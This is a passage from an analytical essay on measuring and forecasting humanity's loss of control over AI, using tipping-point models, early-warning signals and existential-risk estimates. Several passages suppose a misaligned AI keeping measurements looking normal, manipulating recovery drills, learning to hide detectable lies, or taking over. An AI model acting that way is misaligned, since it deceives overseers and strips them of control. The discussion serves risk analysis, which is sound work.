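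For a gradual loss, it is better to give several levels and say when the chances fell below each of them. The invented example would look like this:

| Level | Expected chance falls below it | Best-response chance falls below it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Between months 6 and 12 | Between months 18 and 24 |
| 20% | Between months 12 and 18 | Between months 18 and 24 |
| 5% | Between months 18 and 24 | Between months 24 and 30 |

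This shows that humans had probably lost control by month 12, given how they were likely to behave, but that they still had an even chance or better for at least another six months if they all did their best. A report that gave only month 24 would omit both facts.

Forecasts need more care than accounts of the past because today's expected chance already allows for any decline the forecaster foresees. A forecast of gradual decline should therefore show the best-response chance, which can fall predictably as people lose options while they delay. If it falls by 2 points a year, that is also how much each year of delay reduces the chance that people can still achieve.

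The report should also name a level at which concern begins, high enough to leave time for a response. Suppose people want to act before the best-response chance falls below 50 per cent, governments need five years to agree on a response, and the available figures are two years old. If the chance falls by 2 points a year, it will drop 14 points between the date of the figures and the start of the response. Concern should therefore begin when the available figure falls to 64 per cent. If the decline is likely to speed up as people lose the capacity to respond, the level should be higher.

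To detect a decline in human influence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of GDP that goes to human labour, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and the proportion of popular media that AI produces. For politics, they propose measuring whether traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes and how complex laws have become, as a sign of whether people can still understand them.

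Some evidence is already public. *Signals in the Noise* lists procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings as easy to collect and moderately useful for detecting an institution's drift towards dependence on AI. It also warns that when agents prove useful, the people supervising them check their work less critically and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give up. This won't show up in logs of the agents' actions, so somebody has to study the supervisors, for instance by planting errors in the agents' work and counting how many the supervisors catch.

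Most of these figures measure how much people use AI, not whether they could stop. Two countries might automate the same share of their civil service, but only one might keep enough trained staff to take the work back. A direct test would be to run a tax office without its AI systems for a week. If a government ordered a profitable AI system off the market and the order held, that would also show that people still had influence, even when using it meant losing money.

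### Blurred boundaries and the effects of naming a date

Recoverable and unrecoverable outcomes differ even if nobody can say exactly when a decline becomes irreversible, just as day and night differ even though nobody can name the minute when dusk turns into night. A policy can still set a precise threshold. A law can require drivers to switch on their headlights half an hour after sunset without claiming that night begins exactly then, and a government can decide to act when the best-response chance falls to 64 per cent, even though nothing special happens at that level.

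The boundary can also be unclear for different reasons under the two definitions. Under the probability definition, it is only as precise as the probability level someone chooses, and more evidence couldn't show which level is right. Under the feasibility definition, there may be an exact last day on which recovery is possible, even after a very slow decline, but people don't know which day it is, and more evidence could narrow the range of dates.

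The opposite worry is that naming a date will change how people behave. If a respected forecaster announces that control will be lost for good in 2035, some governments may put off action until 2034, and people who still want to act in 2036 may find that everyone else has given up. Both reactions assume that the best-response chance drops suddenly in 2035. If it is instead falling by 2 points a year, waiting from 2030 to 2034 lowers it by 8 points, and in 2036 it is only 2 points lower than in 2035.

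An interval can have the same problem. If a forecaster says that the point of no return lies between 2030 and 2040, a government reluctant to act may plan for 2040. The forecaster can discourage this by tying the early end of the interval to a particular decision, such as when to start negotiating a treaty, and by stating that the late end is not a deadline. People also shouldn't give up just because the interval has ended. They should stop trying only when further effort could no longer improve their chances enough to be worthwhile, and that may be much later.

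## Using tipping-point models of lost control

If people's best-response chance falls by 2 points a year, anyone who keeps estimating it can see the decline. Other systems hardly change while conditions worsen for years, then collapse with much less warning and stay collapsed when conditions return to what they were. Ecologists and climate scientists describe such systems with tipping-point models, and several writers on AI have suggested that human control could fail in a similar way.

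### A lake that turns murky

In a clear shallow lake, plants on the bottom hold the mud in place, take up nutrients and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae. This helps keep the water clear, which lets in the light the plants need. When farms and towns release more phosphorus into the lake, algae grow faster, but the plants may keep them in check for years. Eventually the algae block out too much light and the plants die. Fish then eat the tiny animals, which have nowhere to hide, and wind stirs up the loose mud, so the water stays too dark for plants to return.

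In one shallow Dutch lake, the plants disappeared in the late 1960s, when phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and returned only once it fell below 0.10. Between those levels the lake could be clear or murky, depending on which it had been before.

A tipping point is a level of a condition, here phosphorus, beyond which a slight further change causes a large change in the system. A sudden collapse therefore doesn't need a large external cause (Scheffer and Carpenter, 2003). According to *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025), the idea began with observations of abrupt social change. The lake's change from clear to murky is a regime shift, a lasting change from one self-maintaining state to another. The gap between 0.20 and 0.10 is an example of hysteresis, meaning that undoing a change takes more than reversing its cause.

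Some lakes instead clear up smoothly as phosphorus falls. Ecologists reviewed 135 papers on freshwater ecosystems and found little evidence of regime shifts, even though they had picked papers whose titles and keywords mentioned sudden or non-linear change. So even for lakes, researchers have to show hysteresis case by case.

### An equation for human influence

A simple equation can produce the same behaviour:

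dx/dt = p + x − x³

To apply the equation to AI, let x stand for human influence over AI systems and the future, and p for the support that influence receives from sources such as laws or an economy that needs human workers. Both scales are arbitrary, so a negative x means only that influence is low. The left side is the speed at which influence changes. The x on the right makes gains and losses reinforce themselves, because people with influence can use it to get more. The −x³ stops influence from rising or falling without limit. Nobody has fitted this equation to data on human influence, so the numbers below follow only from its form.

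Influence stops changing where dx/dt is zero. With p at 0, that happens at x = 1, 0 and −1. The states at 1 and −1 are stable, since influence returns to them after a small disturbance. The state at 0 is the dividing line between them. Influence that starts above 0 settles at 1, and influence that starts below 0 settles at −1.

As support weakens, the high state moves down and the dividing line moves up. At p = −0.3, the stable states are near 0.79 and −1.13, with the dividing line near 0.34. When p reaches −0.385, the high state and the dividing line meet at x = 0.577, where the slope of x − x³ is zero. If support falls any lower, the high state no longer exists, and influence falls to the low state, which is near −1.16 at p = −0.4.

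Returning support to its earlier level doesn't reverse the collapse. At p = −0.3 influence stays near −1.13, at p = 0 it stays at −1, and at p = 0.38 it reaches only −0.63. Influence climbs back to the high state only when p rises above 0.385, where the low state disappears.

The size of this gap depends on how strongly influence reinforces itself. Halving the reinforcement, by writing x/2 instead of x, moves the two thresholds to −0.136 and 0.136. Influence then collapses sooner as support falls, but recovers with much less support. With no reinforcement, influence follows support down and back up along the same path. So anyone who expects lost influence to be hard to regain for this reason needs evidence of how strong the reinforcement is, not just that it exists.

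### Where the point of no return lies in the model

Suppose that support drops suddenly from −0.3 to −0.4, past the tipping point. Influence starts to fall from 0.79, but slowly. If people restore support to −0.3 while x is still above 0.34, influence climbs back to 0.79. If x is already below 0.34, the same restoration comes too late and influence sinks to −1.13. The point of no return is the moment when influence crosses the dividing line, about 14.6 units of time after support crossed −0.385. (The unit is the model's own. At p = −0.3, half of a small disturbance fades in 0.8 units.)

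The dividing line also depends on how far people can restore support.

| Support restored to | Dividing line | Latest time to restore it (units after the drop to −0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.38 | 0.52 | 10.2 |
| −0.3 | 0.34 | 14.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 16.2 |
| 0.2 | −0.21 | 16.6 |

A much stronger rescue gains little extra time. Influence takes 14.6 time units to fall from 0.79 to 0.34, but only 2 more to reach −0.21. It falls most slowly near 0.58, just below where the high state used to be, and then speeds up. People who saw only the slow part could easily think they had much more time.

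If people can never raise support above 0.2, they can't recover once x is below −0.21, and hysteresis becomes irreversibility. If they could raise it above 0.385, they could restore influence from any level, so the model would have no point of no return. This is the feasibility test again, with the achievable levels of support as the available actions.

People may have other options, however. Lake managers can often clear a murky lake by temporarily removing fish, which gives the plants a chance to return. The equivalent for human influence would be a single push that raised x from −1.13 to above 0.34 while support stayed at −0.3. A coordinated shutdown might do this if it put people back in charge of enough decisions at once. An analyst who overlooks such a push may put the point of no return too early.

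### Slow change, shocks and speed

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three ways a system can tip. In one, conditions change slowly until they pass a threshold, as when support drifts below −0.385.

A shock can also tip a system, even if the underlying conditions stay the same. On the coral reefs that Scheffer and Carpenter describe, a disease struck the dense population of sea urchins that had been eating the algae, and algae quickly overgrew the reefs. In the worked equation, a shock has to push influence from the high state past the dividing line, which takes a drop of 1 when p is 0, 0.45 when p is −0.3, and 0.11 when p is −0.38. Similarly, in Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, a cyberattack brings down a society weakened by years of smaller harms.

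Finally, a system can tip because conditions change too fast for it to keep up, even though a stable state exists the whole time. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (O'Keeffe and Wieczorek, 2019) studies a model of plants and the animals that graze on them. If the plants' growth rate rises slowly, the animals multiply and keep the plants short. If it rises too fast, the plants become overgrown before there are enough animals to eat them. Animals get less from overgrown plants, which may be poor food or hide predators, so the plants grow even taller and the animals die out.

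Ashwin and colleagues calculate the critical speed for a simple case:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

Here λ rises at a constant speed r, and μ is a fixed positive number. The stable state is at x = −λ − √μ, so it moves as λ rises, and x lags behind it. Writing y for x + λ turns the equation into dy/dt = y² − μ + r, which has a stable state only if r is less than μ. With μ at 0.25, x can follow a stable state that moves at a speed of 0.16, with a lag of 0.2. If the stable state moves faster than 0.25, x eventually stops following it and never returns to it.

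Many worries about AI are about speed, for instance that AI systems change within months while laws and training take years. The worked equation can't represent this danger, so anyone who uses it for AI has assumed that speed alone can't cause a loss of control. In the equation, the high state is never below 0.577 and the dividing line is never above 0.577. Influence that starts in the high state therefore isn't lost, however fast support falls, as long as support stays above −0.385.

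### Crossing a threshold briefly

Conditions can pass a tipping point and return before the system tips. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, found that the system avoids tipping if, approximately,

d × R × t² ≤ 16

R is how far conditions go past the threshold at their worst, t is how long they stay past it, and d depends on how quickly the system recovers from disturbances near the threshold. In the worked equation, d is 4√3, or about 6.9. If support dips smoothly to −0.4, R is about 0.015 and support can stay below the threshold for about 12 units of time without tipping the system. If support goes four times as far past the threshold, it can stay there only half as long. The rule holds for small overshoots and slow changes in conditions, and it leaves out random disturbances, which can tip a system even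 if conditions never reach the threshold.

Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, applied this rule to global warming. In their model of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation, the tipping point is at 4°C of warming. When warming went 1°C past it and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C, the circulation collapsed and didn't recover. When warming went 2°C past it but settled within 1,150 years, the circulation weakened sharply and then recovered. Their models of melting ice and ocean circulation allow overshoots lasting centuries, while those of the Indian monsoon and the Amazon forest allow only decades or years. Because the models are deliberately simple and use assumed thresholds, they give stronger evidence that safe overshoots are possible than of how long a real one could last.

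Peter Cox, one of the researchers, concluded that trying to slow and reverse climate change is always worthwhile, according to Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021). Another scientist, Lade, worried that people might misread the study as permission to wait a century. Someone judging a loss of control might also wrongly give up because a threshold has passed, or wrongly delay because overshoots can be safe. How long people have to act depends on how quickly their influence declines once it loses support. Ministries full of experienced staff might keep working for years after governments stop training replacements, but people might lose control over automated trading in an afternoon.

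Reversing course can also cause the collapse it was supposed to prevent. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek compare what happens when a change in conditions stays in place with what happens when it is reversed:

| If the change stays | If the change is reversed | Their term |
|---|---|---|
| No tipping | No tipping | Point of tracking |
| Tipping | No tipping | Point of return |
| Tipping | Tipping | Point of no return |
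| No tipping | Tipping | Point of return tipping |

They found cases of the last kind in two abstract models, but not in the model of grazing animals. An AI example might be a hospital system that works adequately with its agents and could cope if they were withdrawn gradually, but fails if a government removes them all in a week. The "point of no return" in these models is also narrower than the feasibility definition, because it refers to one particular way of reversing the change, and a faster or slower reversal might still succeed.

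### Early-warning signals

Near a tipping point, many systems take longer to recover from small disturbances. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) explains how this "critical slowing down" might provide a warning. When the effects of each disturbance last longer, successive measurements resemble each other more (higher autocorrelation). The effects also accumulate, so the measurements vary more.

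The next table applies their formulas to the high state of the worked equation, with a small random disturbance after every unit of time. The variance would be 1 if each disturbance faded completely before the next.

| Support (p) | High state | Time for half a disturbance to fade | Autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 1.2 |
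| −0.38 | 0.63 | 3.7 | 0.83 | 3.2 |
| −0.384 | 0.60 | 8.7 | 0.92 | 6.8 |

Between −0.3 and −0.384, influence falls by less than a quarter, but disturbances take more than ten times as long to fade. Someone who measured only the level of influence could miss how close it was to collapse.

Scheffer and colleagues report that autocorrelation rose before all eight abrupt climate changes examined in one analysis, including the onset of Antarctic glaciation about 34 million years ago. They also caution that a sudden shock can tip a system without warning, that detecting a rise in autocorrelation may take a long series of measurements, and that warning signals can appear when no tipping point is near.

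Historical examples can make the signals look more reliable than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated a population that usually stays near a stable size but dies out if chance takes it below a critical level. Conditions never changed, so the population never approached the kind of tipping point the signals are meant to detect. It still collapsed in 266 runs (the paper gives the total as both 20,000 and 1,000). Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more before these collapses than in the simulations as a whole, because a population collapses by chance only after an unusual streak of bad luck, which raises both measures.

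A researcher who studies only known collapses could therefore find "warnings" that would have been useless at the time, because each of these populations was still much more likely to recover than to collapse. Boettiger and Hastings compare this to a Californian criminal case in which the prosecution argued that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The state's Supreme Court reversed the guilty verdict in 1968. The chance that someone who matches is innocent also depends on how many other people could match, so it isn't the same as the prosecution's figure.

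Suppose that 2 per cent of societies are about to tip, and that a signal appears in 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the others. A society with the signal would then have only a 7.5 per cent chance of tipping. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) uses the same reasoning to examine whether signals distinguish honey bee colonies that collapse from those that survive. As the title indicates, it finds that hive temperature gives no warning a beekeeper could act on.

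Boettiger and Hastings recommend repeated experiments, which include the cases that don't collapse. They also fitted a specific model of an approaching tipping point to the 266 collapses. This method gave no false alarms, but they don't claim it is immune to the problem.

### Applying the models to AI

Most proposals to apply tipping points to AI are still far from a usable model. Kasirzadeh thinks the mathematics suits her account of accumulating harms, but her paper doesn't apply it in detail. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Krook (2025) predicts a "slow and irrevocable decline" in human autonomy, with a tipping point at which humanity loses control of society to AI systems. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) does give a mathematical model, in which a variable that can measure how misaligned an AI system is stays near zero until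 another quantity passes a critical level, and then jumps. But the paper assumes that this critical level exists, so the model isn't evidence that real systems have one.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026), which models human capability and dependence on AI, comes closest to the worked equation. In its model, people who start out capable and barely dependent stay near full capability until a capability parameter, K, reaches 1, and then lose it abruptly. Those who start out dependent stay at zero capability whatever the value of K, so lowering K again wouldn't help them. The paper fits the model to the decline in average mathematics scores in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, between 2003 and 2022. This is weak evidence about dependence on current AI, because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022 and many other things could have lowered the scores.

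To apply such a model to human control, researchers would have to decide what to measure. They might measure x by counting how often AI systems and the companies that run them obey orders that cost them money. They might measure p by the share of income that goes to human labour, which Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, or by the number of trained staff who can still do essential work without AI. But x and p are hard to separate, since a high share of income is both a source of influence and a result of it. Influence also has several parts. People could lose control over the economy while keeping it over the army, and one loss could then trigger the other. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) addresses overshoots in linked systems, but applying any such criterion to AI would require knowing how strong the links are.

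Researchers also lack the data to find the equations. They can compare many lakes and watch some tip more than once, but nobody has observed humanity losing control over advanced AI. Scheffer and colleagues see having few similar transitions to learn from as a problem even for the climate. Nobody knows whether human influence has two stable states.

People can still reduce the phosphorus entering a lake after the water turns murky. With AI, the people who would restore support are the ones losing influence. Suppose they could restore p to 0 while x is 0.8, but for every point of influence they lose, the highest support they can achieve falls by half a point. The dividing line is then near 0.28. An analyst who assumed they could always restore p to 0 would put the line at 0, and would wrongly think recovery was still possible when x was between 0 and 0.28.

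Unlike a lake, a misaligned AI system can also plan, so it might keep the measurements looking normal while people's influence fell. Financial markets show on a small scale how such planning could undermine early warnings. Scheffer and colleagues note that traders who discover a predictable pattern profit from it until it disappears.

The most promising idea to borrow from this research may be its simplest test, which is to disturb a system slightly and time its recovery. A government could switch off a tax office's AI systems for a day every few months, rather than once for a whole week, and record how long the staff took to get back to normal service. If each recovery took longer than the last, the office would have a reason to rebuild its skills, whether or not a tipping point was near. The results would be harder to trust if the AI systems could influence when the drills took place or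 how the office measured recovery.

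## Counting recoverable and unrecoverable outcomes in existential risk

Drills, forecasts and tipping-point models can help people judge how likely humanity is to recover from a catastrophe. That judgement determines how much the catastrophe adds to an estimate of existential risk, because the estimate includes only the cases from which humanity never recovers. A small difference in the chance of recovery can change which of two dangers looks worse.

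### Why the loss of the future weighs so much

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would believe the opposite.

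If only deaths counted, most people would be right. In a world of 8 billion, the 99 per cent war kills 7.92 billion people and the total war kills 80 million more. But the total war also prevents all later births. If the survivors of the 99 per cent war rebuilt, and humanity then lasted a million years with 100 million births a year, the total war would prevent 100 trillion births, more than 12,000 times the number of people the 99 per cent war kills. If rebuilding took a thousand years in which hardly anyone was born, the 99 per cent war would also prevent about 100 billion births, but the additional loss from the total war would still be roughly 900 times the loss from the 99 per cent war. Rendall, writing about why extinction would be bad, quotes an estimate that the total war would be "something like a million times worse" in terms of people who never live.

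These figures assume that the survivors of the 99 per cent war recover. If they never rebuilt, humanity would lose most of its future in that war too, and the gap between the losses from the two wars would be much smaller.

McMahan (1986) applied similar reasoning to the Cold War debate over whether to risk nuclear war or accept Soviet domination. He argued that the comparison should include future generations, and defended the assumption that ensuring they exist is of the utmost moral importance. People might one day escape Soviet domination, but they could not recover from extinction.

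Bostrom calculated in his 2013 paper that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time, about 10^16 more human lives of normal length are possible. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Ord adds in *The Precipice* that people usually learn to manage a danger by suffering from it and correcting their mistakes, which they could not do after an existential catastrophe.

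### Multiplying by the chance of not recovering

An analyst can build an estimate of existential risk from separate catastrophes. Each one adds

probability of the catastrophe × chance that humanity never recovers from it

The following example uses invented numbers to compare two catastrophes. The first is a worldwide collapse of power grids caused by faulty AI agents. It is fairly likely, but people would probably survive it and repair the grids. The second is an AI takeover, which is much less likely but very hard to undo.

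| Catastrophe | Probability | Chance of recovery | Added existential risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid collapse | 20% | 95% | 1.0 |
| Takeover | 2% | 5% | 1.9 |
| Grid collapse, with a lower chance of recovery | 20% | 90% | 2.0 |

The grid collapse adds about half as much existential risk as the takeover if the chance of recovery is 95 per cent, but slightly more if the chance is 90 per cent. The two add equal risk at 90.5 per cent, and no forecaster can estimate the chance of recovery from an unprecedented disaster that precisely.

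The same error matters much less for the takeover. Raising its chance of recovery from 5 to 10 per cent lowers its contribution only from 1.9 to 1.8 points, whereas a five-point error for the grid collapse doubles the chance of not recovering. Research into recovery is therefore most useful for catastrophes that are likely and that most people assume humanity would survive.

This sum is a forecast, so it should use the expected chance of recovery rather than the best-response chance. In the invented example of the spreading agents, the probability in month 0 of ever reaching the situation in month 18 is at most 22 per cent. If it is 22 per cent, and losing control for good counts as an existential catastrophe, the situation adds about 20 percentage points to the sum based on the expected chance of keeping control. Using the best-response chance, it adds only 11, which would be right only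 if everyone started doing their best in month 18.

Adding the points also assumes that the catastrophes don't overlap. If a takeover begins with an attack on the power grids, an analyst could easily count it under both headings.

### The step from damage to disempowerment in Carlsmith's estimate

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how likely misaligned AI systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. He broke the argument into six claims, with recovery as a separate step, and gave each claim a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

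| Claim | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
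| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

According to these figures, there is a 13.5 per cent chance of failures that cost over a trillion dollars, but in 60 per cent of those cases humanity is not permanently disempowered by 2070. Carlsmith notes that a trillion dollars is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, which is very far from disempowering everyone. He expects serious failures to provoke a response, such as product recalls, new laws, international agreements or even worldwide bans. Nuclear accidents, for example, helped turn countries such as the United States away from nuclear power.

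He also gives reasons why a response might fail. AI capabilities could improve too fast for people to learn from each failure, or safer systems might cost more or do less, which would put cautious developers at a disadvantage. Humans might also stop a system from misbehaving without changing its goals. A developer who penalises a system for lying, for instance, may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect.

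Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022, without giving new figures for the separate claims. A higher probability that damage would grow into disempowerment could account for a revision of that size, but it would have to rise from 40 to about 78 per cent. Progress in AI since 2021 doesn't explain the revision as easily, because even if it were certain that people could build the systems by 2070, the original 5 per cent would rise only to about 8.

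He warns readers not to rely much on the exact numbers. His total ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent when he tried low and high values for each claim, and he says his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. Splitting an argument into many steps can also lower the result, because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability. To check for this, he rewrote the argument with three claims, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. The short version doesn't separately estimate the costly failures that people contain, so it doesn't show how much depends on recovery.

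### What surveys ask about

Published survey results often combine outcomes that Carlsmith kept apart. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In its best-known question, it asks them for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer in 2023 was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. In the next survey, taken in December 2024 but published in September 2026, the median was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and the sample probably had too few people from the leading AI companies.

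The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey that asked a panel of AI experts about events defined by a set number of deaths or amount of damage. For the largest event, the institute asked them to imagine either slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, or rapid progress, in which AI by then matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

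The table compares these questions with one put to people who work on existential risk.

| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Median answer | Must the loss be permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 10% | Yes |
| 59 people at a meeting on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% | Yes |
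| Expert panel, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years in an AI-related catastrophe | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | No |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% | No |

The researchers' 10 per cent and the panel's 10 per cent refer to different events. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, might still leave survivors who could rebuild. A permanent takeover that killed hardly anyone would count for the researchers but not for the panel. Before using the panel's figure in the calculation, an analyst has to estimate how often humanity would fail to recover from such a catastrophe. Under rapid progress, the catastrophe would add 1 percentage point of existential risk if humanity failed to recover in one case in ten, and 5 points if it failed in half of them.

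Combining extinction with disempowerment hides another large difference. Some respondents to the February survey thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely than extinction, and one said that disempowerment might not make the future bad. In a discussion of the results, an AI safety researcher put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 per cent, and mostly agreed with a colleague's guess that a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. Together, these figures imply about a 9 per cent chance of extinction from such a takeover.

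Wording can also produce inconsistent answers. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in general, and others about the same outcomes caused by humans' inability to control AI. The median answer was 5 per cent for the general question and 10 per cent for the narrower one, even though the narrower event can't be more likely. When the organisers of a Harvard event adapted the general question, adding the word "unimpeded" in brackets, the audience's median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to the wording and partly to an audience that had chosen to attend.

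Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how AI Impacts framed the extinction question. Some critics also suspected that only a handful of researchers had answered questions about extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that at least 95 per cent of respondents answered each of the two types of question that mentioned extinction. This resolves the concern about numbers but doesn't address how the wording may have affected the answers.

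A survey's deadline also affects what its results appear to show. An earlier study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A survey with a deadline of 2100 would make the sceptics look confident that humans will stay in charge, although they expected the same change later.

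News reports often leave out these details. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, then an expert panel's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within five years. The panel's study, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, counts harm as catastrophic if, for example, it causes over a million deaths or costs over $100 billion. The dollar threshold is lower than the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which Carlsmith puts at about $160 billion.

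In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, estimated a greater than 10 per cent chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly in its main text, but its opening summary changes the deadline to "this decade", which ends several years sooner. That week the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned of a different outcome, a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He was describing a point of no return that people could survive.

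*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of "doom" from below 0.01 per cent to 99.9 per cent, and notes that the word can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. It lists Christiano at 46 per cent, a figure he gave in 2023 for the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most humans would die in that time at 20 per cent.

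Some members of the public also distinguish between losing control of AI and being destroyed by it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 63 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that humans would become unable to control AI, and 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. At least a tenth of the sample therefore thought the loss of control at least somewhat likely without thinking the same of humanity's destruction. These figures are shares of people, so they can't replace a probability in the sum.

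### The value of waiting

The chance of recovery also affects whether to act now or wait for better information. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this problem for decisions such as whether to build on a wilderness. People who preserve the land can still build on it if they later learn that it has little value, but once they build, they can't get the wilderness back if they learn that it was precious. Preserving the land therefore has an extra value, because it lets people use what they learn.

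The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines the economic term "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. This value exists only if people are uncertain about the outcome and can learn more by waiting.

Suppose a developer can deploy an AI system now or test it first. If the system is safe, deploying it gains 10 units of value. There is a 5 per cent chance that it is dangerous, in which case deploying it permanently loses 150 units. Testing loses 2 units and always detects a dangerous system.

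- Deploying now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 150 = 2.
- Waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 2 = 7.5, because the developer deploys the system only if it is safe.

If people could repair the loss for 20 units, deploying now would be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. Deploying would then be better than waiting, although the system is just as likely to be dangerous.

Usually nobody knows whether a loss would be repairable. In this example, deploying now is the better choice only if the chance that people could repair the loss for 20 units is above about 85 per cent, so someone who is 80 per cent sure of recovery should still wait.

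Waiting is worth less if the test is unreliable. If it catches only half of dangerous systems, waiting is worth 3.75, still more than deploying now. If it catches fewer than about 27 per cent, the developer does better to deploy immediately or, if the stakes are higher, not to deploy at all. A delay with no useful testing would lose 2 units of value and leave the risk unchanged.

Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the quasi-option value from a measure by the economists Dixit and Pindyck. The quasi-option value is how much learning adds to the value of waiting. Here it is 7.5, since waiting is worth 7.5 with a perfect test and 0 without learning. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the net advantage of waiting over acting now, which is 5.5. A developer deciding whether to wait needs the Dixit–Pindyck value.

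For AI, a rival may deploy a similar system while the careful developer is testing. Suppose that everyone shares the gains and losses, whoever deploys. If a rival is certain to deploy an untested system, the careful developer loses 2 units by waiting and still faces the gamble it was trying to avoid, so waiting is worth 0. Waiting is worse than deploying now if the chance of a rival deploying an untested system is above about 73 per cent. This is a reason to restrain the rival as well, because waiting is still worth 7.5 if all developers wait.

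### Thorstad's objection to the value of reducing risk

The argument that the loss of the future outweighs the other harms of an existential catastrophe assumes that humanity would otherwise last a very long time. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this assumption is hard to reconcile with the belief that existential risk is high. If the risk stays high, humanity probably won't last long even if it survives this century, so surviving the century is worth much less than it seems.

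Suppose that every century has a 20 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, and that each century humanity survives is worth 1 unit. If humanity survives this century, it can expect 5 units in total, including this one. The chance of surviving is 80 per cent, so the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 5 = 4 units. Removing this century's risk raises that to 5, a gain of one century's value. The gain is the same at any constant level of risk, because a higher risk makes prevention more effective but leaves a shorter expected future to protect.

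The result changes if the danger is temporary. If after this century the risk falls to 0.1 per cent per century, surviving this century is worth 1,000 units, and removing this century's risk adds 200 units. Ord expects something like this, and thinks humanity could reach "existential security", in which the risk is low and stays low. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good enough reasons to expect such a large and lasting fall. Advanced AI could help bring it about if people kept control of the AI, but it could also create new dangers.

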